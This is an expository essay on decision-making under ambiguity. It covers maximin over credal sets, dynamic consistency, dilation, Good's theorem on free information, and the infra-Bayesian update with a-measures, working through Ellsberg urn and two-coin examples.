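The agent now plans to bet on red in both problems and carries out both plans. But it no longer prefers "black or yellow", whose worst-case value has fallen from 2/3 to 0. That worst case combines the urn without yellow balls, where the probability of "not yellow" is 1, with the urn without black balls, where the probability of red after "not yellow" is 1. The combination makes red certain, although the agent knows that only 30 of the 90 balls are red.

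Epstein and Schneider work through a less extreme version, with b between 1/6 and 1/2. Their theorem requires every distribution to give every colour some chance, and the full range from 0 to 2/3 includes distributions that don't. Before the enlargement, "black or yellow" is worth 2/3 and "red or yellow" is worth 1/2. Afterwards, "black or yellow" is worth only 4/9, while "red or yellow" is still worth 1/2. They acknowledge that the enlargement reverses the usual preference, and conclude that ambiguity makes dynamic consistency problematic in some settings.

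They do not think this discredits rectangular sets in general. In their view, the set that guides an agent's choices partly reflects how the agent reasons backwards from later choices, so it need not be a list of the urns the agent considers possible. An agent can start with a list of possible models, work out the range of probabilities for each next step, and build a rectangular set from those ranges.

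Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the agent learns and when. If the agent learned from the hint whether the ball was red, the original set would not need to be enlarged. Red has probability 1/3 under every distribution, and after "not red" the probability of black can be anything from 0 to 1, so the set already contains every combination of these probabilities.

Rectangular sets suit problems in which the agent is unsure about each step separately. Epstein and Schneider give the example of a quantity that moves up or down by one at each step, where the agent knows only that the chance of moving up lies in some interval around one half. The chance can vary within the interval from step to step, so the worst case after one move doesn't restrict the worst case after the next.

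Researchers in control and operations research rely on the same idea in robust Markov decision processes. In these, an agent moves between states and knows the probabilities of its next state only within limits. In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, showed how to find good policies for such problems by working backwards. If the unknown probabilities for each state and action can vary independently of the rest, the value of a state s is

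V(s) = max over actions a of ( r(s, a) + γ × min over p in P(s, a) of Eₚ[V(s′)] )

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward, γ discounts later rewards, s′ is the next state and P(s, a) is the set of possible distributions for it. The agent takes a separate minimum for every state and action, which is much easier than finding one worst model for a whole policy.

This convenience can make the agent too cautious, much as it did with the urn. Suppose a ferry earns 3 on a crossing with the wind and 1 on a crossing against it. The captain doesn't know which way the wind is blowing, but it blows the same way all day, so a round trip earns 4. A rectangular set also includes days on which the wind reverses between crossings and blows against the ferry both times, so the worst case for a round trip falls to 2.

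The smooth ambiguity model, which averages over distributions instead of taking the worst, also has this difficulty. In *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) find that it needs a condition similar to rectangularity to satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism.

### Letting the update depend on the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff keep both the Ellsberg preferences and dynamic consistency, and give up consequentialism. Their agent still applies Bayes' rule, but only to some of its distributions, and which ones depends on the plan it made and the options it had.

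Their most inclusive rule keeps as many distributions as dynamic consistency allows. Suppose yellow pays 1 and the agent has planned to bet on black. After the hint "not yellow", the agent first finds the distributions under which black is at least as good as any alternative, which are those with b of at least 1/3. The lowest probability of black among these, given the hint, is 1/2. The agent then keeps every distribution that gives black at least that probability after the hint. The probability of black now ranges from 1/2 to 2/3 and that of red from 1/3 to 1/2, so the agent bets on black as planned.

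When yellow pays nothing and the agent plans to bet on red, the same steps keep only the distributions where b is at most 1/3. The probability of red then ranges from 1/2 to 1 and that of black from 0 to 1/2, so the agent bets on red.

When yellow pays 1, the rule has to drop every distribution with b below 1/3. If it dropped only those with b below 1/6, red and black would each have a lowest probability of 1/3 after "not yellow". But Hanany and Klibanoff also let the agent toss a fair coin between the two bets, which wins with probability 1/2, so the agent would prefer the coin toss to the bet it had planned.

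These rules guarantee only that the planned option remains at least as good as the others, not that it remains strictly better. Suppose yellow pays 1 in every case, and the agent can choose option X, which pays 1 on red and 2 on black, option Y, which pays 3 on red and nothing on black, or any mixture of the two. Before anything is revealed, X and Y each have a lowest expected value of 1. An even mixture pays 2 on red and 1 on black, so its expected value is 4/3 whatever b is, and the agent strictly prefers it.

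The agent now hears "not yellow". If its lowest probability for red is above 1/2, Y looks better than the even mixture. If it is below 1/2, a mixture of three parts X to one part Y looks better than the even mixture, because it pays 1.5 on either colour. The agent can stay with its plan only if the lowest probability is exactly 1/2, but then the even mixture and Y are both worth 1.5, so its strict preference becomes a tie. Hanany and Klibanoff use an example of this kind to prove that no update rule that leaves the agent with maximin preferences can always prevent such ties. They also prove that no such rule can always preserve the agent's whole ranking of the available options.

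The main objection is that the agent draws different conclusions from the same hint. After learning "not yellow", it treats black as at least as probable as red in one problem and at most as probable in the other, although the ball and the urn are the same. Hanany and Klibanoff accept this as a consequence of the agent's earlier choice, which depended on the yellow branch. The infra-Bayesian update also depends on that branch, but it records the branch's value instead of discarding distributions.

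### Anticipating the switch

An agent can also keep both the Ellsberg preferences and consequentialism, and accept that it will sometimes want to abandon its plans. It then needs a way to decide what to do in the meantime.

The naive approach is to choose the best plan and assume that one will follow it. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows how this can lead to a certain loss. Suppose an agent can either take the bet on "red or yellow" for free or pay 0.05 to learn whether the ball is yellow. If it pays and the ball is yellow, it wins 1. If the ball is not yellow, it chooses whether to bet on red or on black. The agent plans to pay and bet on black, which seems to be worth 2/3 − 0.05, or about 0.62. But after hearing "not yellow" it switches to red. It therefore ends up with the bet on "red or yellow" less 0.05, which is worse than the free bet whatever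 the colour of the ball.

Siniscalchi agrees that this behaviour is irrational and recommends consistent planning, which dates back to Robert Strotz's work in the 1950s. The agent works out what it will want to do at each later point, then chooses the best plan that it will actually carry out. Here it foresees that it would bet on red, so paying for the hint is worth only 1/3 − 0.05, and it takes the free bet.

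A consistent planner never loses money by failing to predict its own behaviour, but it can still lose the guarantee it wanted. If the agent chooses after the hint, it can count on only a 1/3 probability of winning, whereas binding itself to black beforehand would guarantee 2/3. It would therefore give up almost 1/3 of the prize to commit in advance or, if it had no other way to commit, to avoid the hint.

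### Are the Ellsberg choices a mistake?

Some critics think these difficulties show that the Ellsberg preferences were unreasonable from the start. The economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009) that anyone who sees where the preferences lead should give them up. *Economics and Philosophy* published their essay in a special issue with replies and a rejoinder.

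Al-Najjar and Weinstein use a test of rationality from Gilboa and Schmeidler, under which a choice is rational if the person who made it does not regret it after someone explains the analysis without giving any new information. They think the Ellsberg choices pass this test only while people consider them in isolation.

Their most striking example involves money the agent has already spent. Suppose yellow pays 1 if the agent first pays a fee, and nothing otherwise. The agent then learns whether the ball is yellow and, if it is not, bets on red or black. Without the fee, its best plan is to bet on red, worth 1/3. With the fee, its best plan is to bet on black, worth 2/3 minus the fee, so it pays any fee below 1/3. If the fee is 0.3, a dynamically consistent agent pays and later bets on black. If the fee is 0.4, it does not pay and later bets on red. Yet once the agent learns that the ball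 is not yellow, the two situations differ only in money already spent, and economics students learn early that such sunk costs should not affect a decision.

Siniscalchi replies that this is what giving up consequentialism means. Hanany and Klibanoff designed their rules to let the rest of the problem affect the later choice, so the example restates their approach without revealing a contradiction in it. The later choice also depends on what the fee bought. Fees of 0.1 and 0.3 lead to the same bet on black, because both secure the prize on yellow that made black the safer plan. But Siniscalchi also has doubts about these rules, since an agent that gets the same information in two different problems may perceive different amounts of ambiguity.

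The two sides disagree more sharply about consistent planning. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that a smoker may reasonably throw away his cigarettes, because he cannot argue himself out of an addiction. They argue that an agent that avoids a hint about the urn is protecting itself against its own way of thinking about probability, which it is free to change. Siniscalchi answers that the agent has already had its chance to reconsider. If it still prefers black before the hint and red after it, he argues, theorists should accept both preferences, because they have no neutral grounds for accepting the smoker's urge but rejecting the agent's change of preference.

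Siniscalchi's defence makes the agent coherent, but it also protects almost any reversal from criticism. A maximin agent has a reason to regret switching that doesn't depend on what Al-Najjar and Weinstein think of its preferences. It uses the rule to secure the best guarantee it can, and switching lowers that guarantee from 2/3 to 1/3. This is an argument for keeping the plan, and it doesn't count against the Ellsberg preferences.

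Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object to calling a credal set a belief, because economists expect beliefs to change only in response to facts. They argue that with credal sets, either the update depends on something besides the facts, as in Hanany and Klibanoff's rules, or the agent expects to reverse its own plans. They attribute the Ellsberg choices to a habit of suspicion. The habit is useful in ordinary life, where a stranger who offers a bet on an urn may have filled it to his own advantage, but people carry it into experiments where nobody can change the odds.

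That explanation may well account for part of how people behave in laboratories, but it gives an agent no way to choose a prior when the agent has no good reason to prefer one to another. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein themselves credit Bewley, Gilboa and Schmeidler with exposing weaknesses in the foundations of economics, since Bayesian methods do not settle what makes a belief reasonable.

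Hill (2020) contends that economists have formalised dynamic consistency wrongly, and that a better version removes the conflict with preferences like Ellsberg's. His earlier survey describes choices over time as the main point of dispute between Bayesians and their critics. It argues that even if the Bayesians are right about those choices, one must weigh this failing of the rival theories against their better use of evidence.

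## Two coins and the cost of free information

In Ellsberg's urn, a maximin agent that updated prior by prior abandoned its plan after one of two possible hints, but with two coins it can do so after either hint. Coin X is fair. Coin Y lands heads with probability y, and the agent knows only that y is between 0 and 1. Somebody tosses both coins independently, out of sight, and tells the agent only whether they landed the same way up.

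The coins match if both land heads, which has probability ½y, or both land tails, which has probability ½(1 − y). So

P(match) = ½y + ½(1 − y) = ½

whatever y is. A match is no more likely with one bias than with another, so the answer is no evidence about y. It does affect the probability that X landed heads. By Bayes' rule,

P(X heads | match) = ½y / ½ = y

P(X heads | no match) = ½(1 − y) / ½ = 1 − y

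Before the answer, every distribution in the credal set gave heads on X a probability of ½. After either answer, their probabilities for heads on X cover the whole range from 0 to 1. This is an example of dilation, in which the range of probabilities for an event widens whatever the evidence turns out to be.

The widening makes sense because, after a match, X shows heads exactly when Y does. An agent with no idea how likely Y was to land heads now has no idea how likely X is to have landed heads. The same is true after a mismatch, when X shows heads exactly when Y shows tails.

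### A ticket that the agent refuses after either answer

Suppose the agent can buy a ticket for 0.4 that pays 1 if X landed heads. Before hearing the answer, the ticket is worth 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 to the agent under every distribution, so the agent wants it. After a match it is worth y − 0.4, and after a mismatch it is worth 0.6 − y. Either value can be as low as −0.4. Declining is worth 0, so a maximin agent refuses the ticket after either answer.

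An agent that foresees this values hearing the answer at 0 and buying the ticket in ignorance at 0.1. It will pay any fee below 0.1 to stay uninformed. Its four possible policies show what it loses:

| Policy | Y always tails (y = 0) | Y fair (y = ½) | Y always heads (y = 1) | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy after either answer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Buy only after a match | −0.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
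| Buy only after a mismatch | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Never buy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent that hears the answer never buys, and so does 0.1 worse than if it always bought, under every distribution in its set. In Ellsberg's urn, switching to red did better if there were no black balls. Here refusing doesn't do better for any bias, so it doesn't protect the agent against a bad case.

Dilation does harm only when it changes what the agent does. If the agent knew y was between 0.45 and 0.55, the probability of heads would still spread from ½ to that range, but the ticket would be worth at least 0.05 after either answer, so the agent would buy it.

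### Good's theorem

A Bayesian would never pay to avoid the answer, because free information cannot lower the expected utility of an agent with a single prior. I. J. Good proved this in 1967, and Frank Ramsey had sketched an earlier version in notes published after his death. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) set out the proof and ask what happens to the result when the agent has a credal set. Information is free in Good's sense if getting it changes neither the options nor the utilities of their outcomes. Learning the murderer's name before reading a detective novel is not free, because it spoils the novel.

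Let f(a, k) be the probability of answer k multiplied by the expected utility of option a given that answer. An agent that chooses without the answer must pick one option for all cases, and an agent that waits can pick a different option for each. Good's theorem is the inequality

sum over k of ( max over a of f(a, k) ) ≥ max over a of ( sum over k of f(a, k) )

It holds because the agent that waits can still choose the option it would have chosen without waiting. For instance, a Bayesian who is sure that Y always lands heads values the ticket at 0.1 without the answer. With the answer, she buys only after a match, and this plan is worth 0.3. A Bayesian who is sure that Y is fair gets 0.1 either way.

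The maximin agent meets most of Good's conditions. The answer is free, and the agent applies Bayes' rule to each of its distributions. But it does not maximise expected utility under one distribution. For the ticket, the two calculations are

before the answer: min over y of ( ½(y − 0.4) + ½(0.6 − y) ) = 0.1

after the answer: ½ × min over y of (y − 0.4) + ½ × min over y of (0.6 − y) = −0.4

In the first calculation, y cancels. In the second, the agent assumes that Y always lands tails when it has seen a match, and that Y always lands heads when it has seen a mismatch, but no single coin can satisfy both assumptions.

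Bradley and Steele trace the problem to the failure of ordinary independence, using a decision tree adapted from the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld's 1988 work. Suppose an agent prefers option A to option B, but prefers a gamble that gives B if event Z occurs and a third option C otherwise to the same gamble with A in place of B. If it chooses after learning whether Z occurred, it will take A whenever Z occurs, which amounts to the gamble it likes less. It will therefore pay to choose before it learns. Under any rule that ranks all options but reverses preferences in this way, as maximin does in Ellsberg's urn, the agent will in some case pay to avoid information.

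Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information* that Good's theorem also requires the agent to be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule, a premise that even a Bayesian may not meet. If the agent doubts this, rationality can require it to refuse free and relevant information. The maximin agent is in a similar position, since it too expects to respond to the information in a way it now considers a mistake.

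### Which credal sets dilate

Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, describe dilation as a uniform loss of precision that conflicts with the result of Ramsey and Good. Evidence dilates event A if, for every possible answer k,

lowest P(A | k) ≤ lowest P(A) ≤ highest P(A) ≤ highest P(A | k)

The dilation is strict if the two outer inequalities are strict. In a 1993 paper, Seidenfeld and Wasserman worked out which sets of distributions produce dilation. Their conditions concern whether A and the evidence might be related.

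Strict dilation requires the credal set to contain a distribution under which A and the answer are independent. The answer must lower the probability of A under one distribution in the set and raise it under another. A convex set also contains every mixture of these two, and under one of them the answer leaves the probability of A unchanged.

Strict dilation is certain to occur if, for each answer, some distribution that gives A its lowest prior probability makes A less probable after that answer, and some distribution that gives A its highest prior probability makes it more probable. The coins meet this condition. Every distribution gives heads on X the same prior probability, which is therefore both the lowest and the highest. A match makes heads less probable if y is below ½ and more probable if y is above it, and a mismatch does the reverse.

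The agent learns whether the coins match, which can be relevant to X even though the tosses of X and Y are independent. A match is independent of X only if Y is fair. If the agent knew that Y was fair, the probability of heads on X would not dilate. It also would not dilate if the agent knew that y was at least 0.7, since a match would then raise the probability to between 0.7 and 1.

Dilation has proved hard to characterise exactly. Arthur Paul Pedersen and Gregory Wheeler proposed characterisations in 2014 and 2015, but *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2019) showed that they fail in some cases.

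### Are the beliefs at fault?

The philosopher Roger White thinks the problem lies in the beliefs. The blog post *Is Imprecise Credence Rational?* (2008) summarises a talk in which he argued that someone with no idea whether a proposition is true should give it a probability of ½ rather than a range from 0 to 1. Suppose you have no idea whether q is true. A friend who knows takes a fair coin, writes whichever of "q" and "not q" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side, and hides which side is heads. The coin lands with "q" showing, so q is true exactly if the coin landed heads.

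White's game has the same structure as the two coins, with the truth of q replacing coin Y and seeing "q" replacing a match. If your probability for q initially ranged from 0 to 1, then after you see "q", your probability for heads has that range too. White finds this absurd, because seeing "q" seems to give you no evidence about how a fair coin landed. If your probability for heads stays at ½, your probability for q must also be ½. But seeing "q" also seems to give you no evidence about q, so your probability for q should have been ½ from the start.

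The weak point is the claim that seeing "q" gives you no information about the toss. A Bayesian who starts with a probability of 0.3 for q will lower her probability for heads to 0.3 when she sees "q". For a Bayesian, the claim is true only if her initial probability for q is ½. White needs a separate reason to start there, and the natural one is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when the evidence favours none of them. But suppose exactly one of three suspects is guilty and you have no evidence about any of them. If you treat guilty and not guilty as equally likely for each suspect, the three probabilities of guilt add up to 1½. Applying the principle therefore requires a rule for choosing the alternatives, which ignorance alone does not provide.

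James M. Joyce, who defends sets of probabilities as a model of rational belief, accepts the dilation. On this view, the agent has learned that X is tied to something it knows very little about, so a wide range is appropriate. Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, argues that Joyce's account leads to inconsistent beliefs when combined with Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which requires your present probability for an event to agree with the one you expect to have later. The agent with two coins knows that its range for heads will soon run from 0 to 1, so Reflection seems to require it to adopt that range now, even though it knows that X is fair. Topey concludes that defenders of sets of probabilities must either find a compelling reason to reject Reflection or accept precise probabilities in White's case.

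Whether this example counts against the beliefs depends largely on whether Reflection applies to the range or to each distribution in it. Under a distribution with bias y, the probability will move to y or to 1 − y with equal chances. These average ½, its present value, so each distribution satisfies the principle. The two possible later ranges are identical, but a distribution near the top of one is near the bottom of the other, and comparing only the ranges loses this information. That seems a good reason to apply the principle to the distributions, which leaves little evidence that the beliefs have gone wrong.

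### Is the decision rule at fault?

Bradley and Steele's *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation* examines whether a different update rule or a restriction on credal sets could avoid dilation. In their paper on free evidence, they say that dilation is not a good reason to stop updating prior by prior, and they blame maximin instead.

They replace it with a strict form of the unanimity rule. After either a match or a mismatch, buying the ticket is better under some distributions and worse under others, so the agent may buy it or decline. So when the agent decides whether to hear the answer, it doesn't know if it will then buy the ticket. If Y always lands heads, hearing the answer could be worth −0.2, 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the later choices. Staying uninformed is worth 0.1, less any fee. Neither option is clearly better, so the rule permits both.

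Bradley and Steele prove that this rule never requires an agent to avoid free information. The rule permits whatever a Bayesian with one of the distributions would choose after each answer. So at least one permitted way of acting on the answer has at least as high an expected utility, under that distribution, as staying uninformed. They think no plausible rule for credal sets can do better, and they accept that the agent may sometimes pay to avoid learning the answer.

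The weaker guarantee holds only if the agent doesn't know how it will choose when the rule leaves the choice open. A machine needs some method for making those choices, and its designer may know the method. If the machine uses maximin, it will refuse the ticket after either answer, so paying to avoid the answer is again better.

Other writers are more willing to accept ignorance. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Seidenfeld studied a problem much like the two coins in 2008, and also discussed cases in which a person values not knowing for its own sake. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that an agent with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant to the agent's prediction. An agent that ignores the answer about the coins keeps its 0.1 without paying anyone to withhold the answer.

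### Choosing the policy before the answer

Always ignoring information would be a poor rule. If the agent knew that y was at least 0.7, buying only after a match would guarantee 0.15, more than the 0.1 from always buying. An agent that commits to a policy in advance can handle both cases. If y could be anywhere from 0 to 1, it picks the first row of the table and buys the ticket whatever the answer, but if it knows that y is at least 0.7, it buys only after a match.

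Free information can never hurt such an agent. Any choice it could make without the information is still available as a policy that makes that choice whatever the answer. The information can therefore only add policies, so the highest guaranteed value cannot fall. This argument works for maximin as well as for expected utility.

Choosing a policy in advance assumes that the agent will carry it out. Bradley and Steele reject this assumption in favour of consistent planning, and give the example of Odysseus, who would most like to remain untied, hear the sirens and stay on board. He knows that he would jump, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. The agent with two coins likewise needs a way to bind itself, such as a standing order with the ticket seller or a program that it cannot rewrite after getting the answer.

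The agent's choice also depends on when it starts planning. An agent that first considers the ticket after hearing about a match has no earlier policy to keep, so it refuses. Another agent with the same information about the same coins buys the ticket because it made its plan a minute earlier. Planning for every answer also soon requires a lot of computation. If ten yes-or-no answers arrive before a single decision to buy or decline, there are 1,024 sequences of answers and 2 to the power of 1,024 policies.

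The infra-Bayesian update is meant to make the mast unnecessary.

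## An update that remembers the branches not taken

An agent that commits to a policy in advance avoids the reversals in the urn and coin problems, but it needs some way to bind itself. In August 2020 Kosoy and Appel published an update rule that leads to the same choices without binding. The agent keeps track of how probable each distribution made the evidence and how much the agent would have earned if the evidence had been different, both of which prior-by-prior updating discards.

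### Measures with a constant attached

Diffractor and Vanessa use an example to explain why an update should keep track of how much probability each distribution gave to the observation. One distribution gave it a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01. Prior-by-prior updating rescales both to a total of 1 and treats them alike from then on, although the first gave the observation fifty times the probability. The agent can avoid this by skipping the division in Bayes' rule. It removes the outcomes that the evidence rules out and leaves the rest of each distribution at its original size. The result is a measure, which is like a probability distribution except that its total, or mass, need not be 1.

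This is not enough to preserve the agent's plan in Ellsberg's urn. After "not yellow", each distribution leaves a mass of 1/3 on red and b on black. The lowest value is 1/3 for a bet on red and 0 for a bet on black, so the agent still switches to red when yellow pays 1. Betting on black looks bad if the urn has few black balls, but most of that bet's original value was in the yellow branch, so the agent has to record the value of that branch as well.

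An a-measure does this. It is a pair (m, c), where m is a measure and c is a constant of at least 0. (Infra-Bayesians usually write the constant as b, but b is already the probability of black.) If f gives the payoff in each outcome, the value of f under the pair is

m(f) + c

where m(f) is the sum of the payoffs, each multiplied by the mass on its outcome. The "a" stands for "affine", the mathematical term for a linear function plus a constant. An ordinary distribution p is the pair (p, 0), and an agent with a set of pairs values f by the lowest result in the set. Payoffs run from 0 to 1, which any bounded utility can be rescaled to do.

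### The two steps of the update

Let L be the evidence, written as a function that equals 1 in outcomes consistent with it and 0 elsewhere. Let g be what the agent's plan would have paid in the other outcomes. The first step, which Aryal and colleagues call the raw update, changes every pair in the set as follows:

(m, c) → (m·L, c + m((1 − L)g))

The update removes the measure's mass outside L and adds to the constant the value that the plan would have earned there. For the urn, the new constant is 2/3 − b if yellow pays 1, and 0 if yellow pays nothing.

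The second step restores the scale. Let V₀ be the lowest value in the new set if the agent receives 0 in every remaining outcome, and V₁ the lowest value if it receives 1 in every remaining outcome. The agent subtracts V₀ from every constant, then divides every measure and constant by V₁ − V₀. The value of any bet therefore becomes

(value after the first step − V₀) / (V₁ − V₀)

and the constant payoffs 0 and 1 are again worth 0 and 1.

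| Bet after "not yellow" | No black balls (b = 0) | No yellow balls (b = 2/3) | Lowest | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, when yellow pays 1 | 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 | 1/3 + 0 = 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black, when yellow pays 1 | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 | 2/3 + 0 = 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Red, when yellow pays 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black, when yellow pays 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

If yellow pays 1, V₀ is 0 and V₁ is 1, so the second step changes nothing and the agent bets on black, as it planned. If yellow pays nothing, V₀ is 0 and V₁ is 1/3, so every value triples and the agent bets on red, as it planned.

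Oddly, red is worth 1 in the second problem, as much as a certain win. But before the hint, the agent was already indifferent between a bet on red and a bet on "red or black". Both guaranteed 1/3, because the worst urn for "red or black" has no black balls.

If the evidence does not rule an outcome out completely, the value of L at that outcome is the likelihood of the evidence given the outcome. In the orchard problem, "cold" has a likelihood of 0.8 if frost is coming and 0.2 if it is not. Suppose the grower plans to leave her trees open after "mild", and all utilities are divided by 10. If frost has a prior probability of 0.5, the constant is 0.4, the chance of a mild forecast and no frost. Covering the trees after "cold" is then worth 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and leaving them open is worth 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. These are the lowest values across the probabilities in her set, and they match the 7 and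 5 for the two complete policies.

### The coins again, and a plan that is consistent but poor

In the two-coin example, prior-by-prior updating led the agent to refuse a ticket that it wanted before it heard the answer. To keep payoffs between 0 and 1, suppose the agent starts with 0.4. Buying the ticket then pays 1 if coin X landed heads and 0 otherwise, and declining pays 0.4.

Suppose the agent plans to buy after either answer and learns that the coins match. After a mismatch, it would have won whenever X landed heads and Y tails, so the constant is ½(1 − y). Buying is worth ½y + ½(1 − y) = ½ for every bias. Declining is worth 0.2 + ½(1 − y), which can be as low as 0.2. After rescaling, these worst cases are 1 for buying and 0.4 for declining, so the agent buys. It also buys after a mismatch, by the same calculation with heads and tails on Y exchanged.

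Suppose the agent had planned to decline after a mismatch. The constant is then 0.2 for every bias. Buying after a match is worth ½y + 0.2, which can be as low as 0.2, and declining is worth 0.4, so the agent declines. If it had planned to buy only after a match, it corrects the plan and never buys. If it had planned never to buy, it keeps that plan, even though always buying would guarantee it 0.1 more.

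The update therefore leads the agent to the best action on the current branch, given what it would have done on the others. A joint change on several branches might be better still, but the agent can find this out only by comparing complete policies, and the number of policies grows just as fast as before.

### Why the order of the options stays the same

The proof of dynamic consistency is short. Suppose the agent's plan gives g outside L, and the agent is comparing two ways to continue inside L, with payoffs f and f′. Before the evidence, a pair (m, c) gives the plan that continues with f the value

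m(Lf + (1 − L)g) + c

After the first step, the same pair gives f the value

(m·L)(f) + c + m((1 − L)g)

These are equal because the value of a sum of payoffs is the sum of their values. This holds for every pair in the set, and for both f and f′, so the lowest values are also the same before and after. The second step subtracts V₀ from both lowest values and divides both by the same positive number, which preserves their order and any tie between them. The agent therefore prefers f to f′ after the evidence exactly when it preferred the plan with f to the plan with f′ before.

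The agent can also update as evidence arrives. As long as the plan stays the same, updating on one piece of evidence and then another gives the same result as updating on both at once.

The second step fails if V₁ equals V₀, since it would require dividing by zero. Suppose yellow and red pay nothing, and the agent is told that the ball is black. The urn may have contained no black balls, so V₀ and V₁ are both 0. Before the agent was told the colour, nothing it could do in the black branch would have raised its guarantee, so it has no preference about what to do there, even between a certain win and nothing. A Bayesian has the same problem with evidence she gave probability zero, but the maximin agent can have it even when most distributions in the set gave the evidence a substantial probability.

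### One prior gives back Bayes' rule

If the set contains only one distribution p, the first step turns it into the pair (p·L, p((1 − L)g)). V₀ is then p((1 − L)g), and V₁ is that amount plus P(L), the probability of the evidence. The rescaled value of f is

( p(Lf) + p((1 − L)g) − p((1 − L)g) ) / P(L) = p(Lf) / P(L)

which is the expected value of f given L under Bayes' rule. The plan cancels. This is why a Bayesian can forget the branches that did not happen and still carry out her plans. With several distributions, the constants usually differ, so subtracting the same V₀ from all of them cannot remove them all.

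A credal set therefore usually stops being a credal set once the agent updates it. Suppose yellow pays ½. After "not yellow" and rescaling by V₁ = 2/3, the two corners of the urn become

- **No black balls:** a mass of ½ on red, none on black, and a constant of ½.
- **No yellow balls:** a mass of ½ on red, 1 on black, and a constant of 0.

Neither corner is a probability distribution, and no credal set would lead to the same choices. Under any credal set, halving a bet's prize halves its value. Here a bet that pays 1 on black is worth ½, because of the first corner, and so is a bet that pays ½ on black. Raising the prize on black from ½ to 1 also added nothing to the agent's guarantee before the hint, since the worst case was then an urn with no black balls.

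When yellow pays 1 or 0, in each case one corner is the worst for every bet, so the agent behaves like a Bayesian. If yellow pays 1, the agent acts as though the urn has no yellow balls. If yellow pays 0, it acts as though the urn has no black balls. Maximum likelihood updating assumes no yellow balls in both cases.

### Describing beliefs by the values they assign

An infradistribution is a set of a-measures that is closed, convex and scaled so that the constant payoffs 0 and 1 keep their values. It can also be described without listing any a-measures. Let h(f) be the lowest value that the set gives to f. The function h has three main properties besides continuity:

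- **It is concave.** A mixture of two bets is worth at least the average of their values, weighted in the same way. One a-measure has to serve as the worst case for the whole mixture, whereas each bet alone can have its own.
- **It is monotone.** Raising a payoff never lowers the value, because no outcome has negative mass.
- **It is normalised,** so h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1.

Kosoy and Appel also proved the converse, that every continuous function with these properties comes from an infradistribution. To make the match one-to-one, they add to each set every pair that never lowers the value of any bet. Some of these pairs contain negative mass, offset by a large enough constant, but they don't affect the agent's choices. This correspondence is a case of Legendre-Fenchel duality. As in Gilboa and Schmeidler's proof, h is the lower envelope of a family of planes, here one for each a-measure.

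The correspondence shows how much each kind of belief assumes:

| Belief | As a set | As a function h |
|---|---|---|
| Single distribution | One pair (p, 0) | Linear |
| Credal set | A pair (p, 0) for every p in C | Concave, and scaling a bet or adding a constant does the same to its value |
| Infradistribution | Pairs (m, c) | Concave, monotone and normalised |

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the middle row from certainty-independence. When yellow pays ½, the updated agent breaks that axiom because it values a bet on black no more highly than a half-and-half mix of that bet with nothing.

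Written in terms of h, the whole update takes one line. If (f, g) stands for receiving f inside L and g outside it, then

new h(f) = ( h(f, g) − h(0, g) ) / ( h(1, g) − h(0, g) )

The agent judges a continuation by the value of the complete plan that contains it. Kosoy and Appel consider two parts of their work new, the extra data that make the update consistent and the link to agents that learn by acting. They do not claim to have invented sets of probabilities or nonlinear expectations, on which the mathematician Shige Peng has written a book.

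How to read an infradistribution as a claim about the world is less clear. A credal set can be read as a claim that the true distribution is one of its members. A reader of the introductory post by Diffractor and Vanessa asked in the comments what fact could make one set of a-measures right and another wrong. The two replied that a credal set guarantees a minimum expected utility if it contains the true distribution and guarantees nothing otherwise, while a general infradistribution guarantees a minimum that varies with the true distribution. They compared an infradistribution to a fuzzy property, which a distribution can have to a greater or lesser degree.

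This account is reasonable for an agent's initial infradistribution. It fits an updated one less well, because the constant then depends on what a yellow draw would have paid, which is not a property of the ball or the urn.

### Combining hypotheses with and without weights

An agent can combine several infradistributions in two ways, and Aryal and colleagues build their agent's beliefs from both. In a classical mixture, each infradistribution is a hypothesis with a weight. The agent finds a bet's worst-case value over the a-measures in each hypothesis, then averages these values by weight. A Knightian mixture is the union of the hypotheses' sets of a-measures and has no weights, so the value of a bet is its lowest value under any hypothesis.

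For example, one hypothesis might be that the urn contains no more black balls than yellow ones, so that b is between 0 and 1/3. Another might be that it contains at least as many, so that b is between 1/3 and 2/3. A bet on black is worth 0 under the first and 1/3 under the second. The bet is worth 0 under their union and 1/6 under a mixture with equal weights, which is the same as a single credal set in which b runs from 1/6 to 1/2.

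The difference matters most for hypotheses under which every action turns out badly. Suppose an agent can work or call its parents, and a meteor may be about to strike. On an ordinary day, work is worth 0.6 and the call 0.5. If the meteor strikes, work is worth 0 and the call 0.02. In a union, the agent assumes the meteor will strike, so it calls. In a mixture that gives the meteor a weight of 0.05, work is worth 0.57 and the call 0.476, so the agent works. If the meteor made every action equally worthless, it would not affect the choice in the mixture, but in the union the agent would have no reason to prefer any action.

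When evidence arrives, the agent can update each hypothesis in a mixture separately. It multiplies each hypothesis's weight by that hypothesis's V₁ − V₀, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If each hypothesis contains only one distribution, V₁ − V₀ is the probability it gives the evidence, and the update is Bayes' rule. If a hypothesis contains several, V₁ − V₀ measures how much of the agent's guarantee is still at stake, which depends on the agent's plan.

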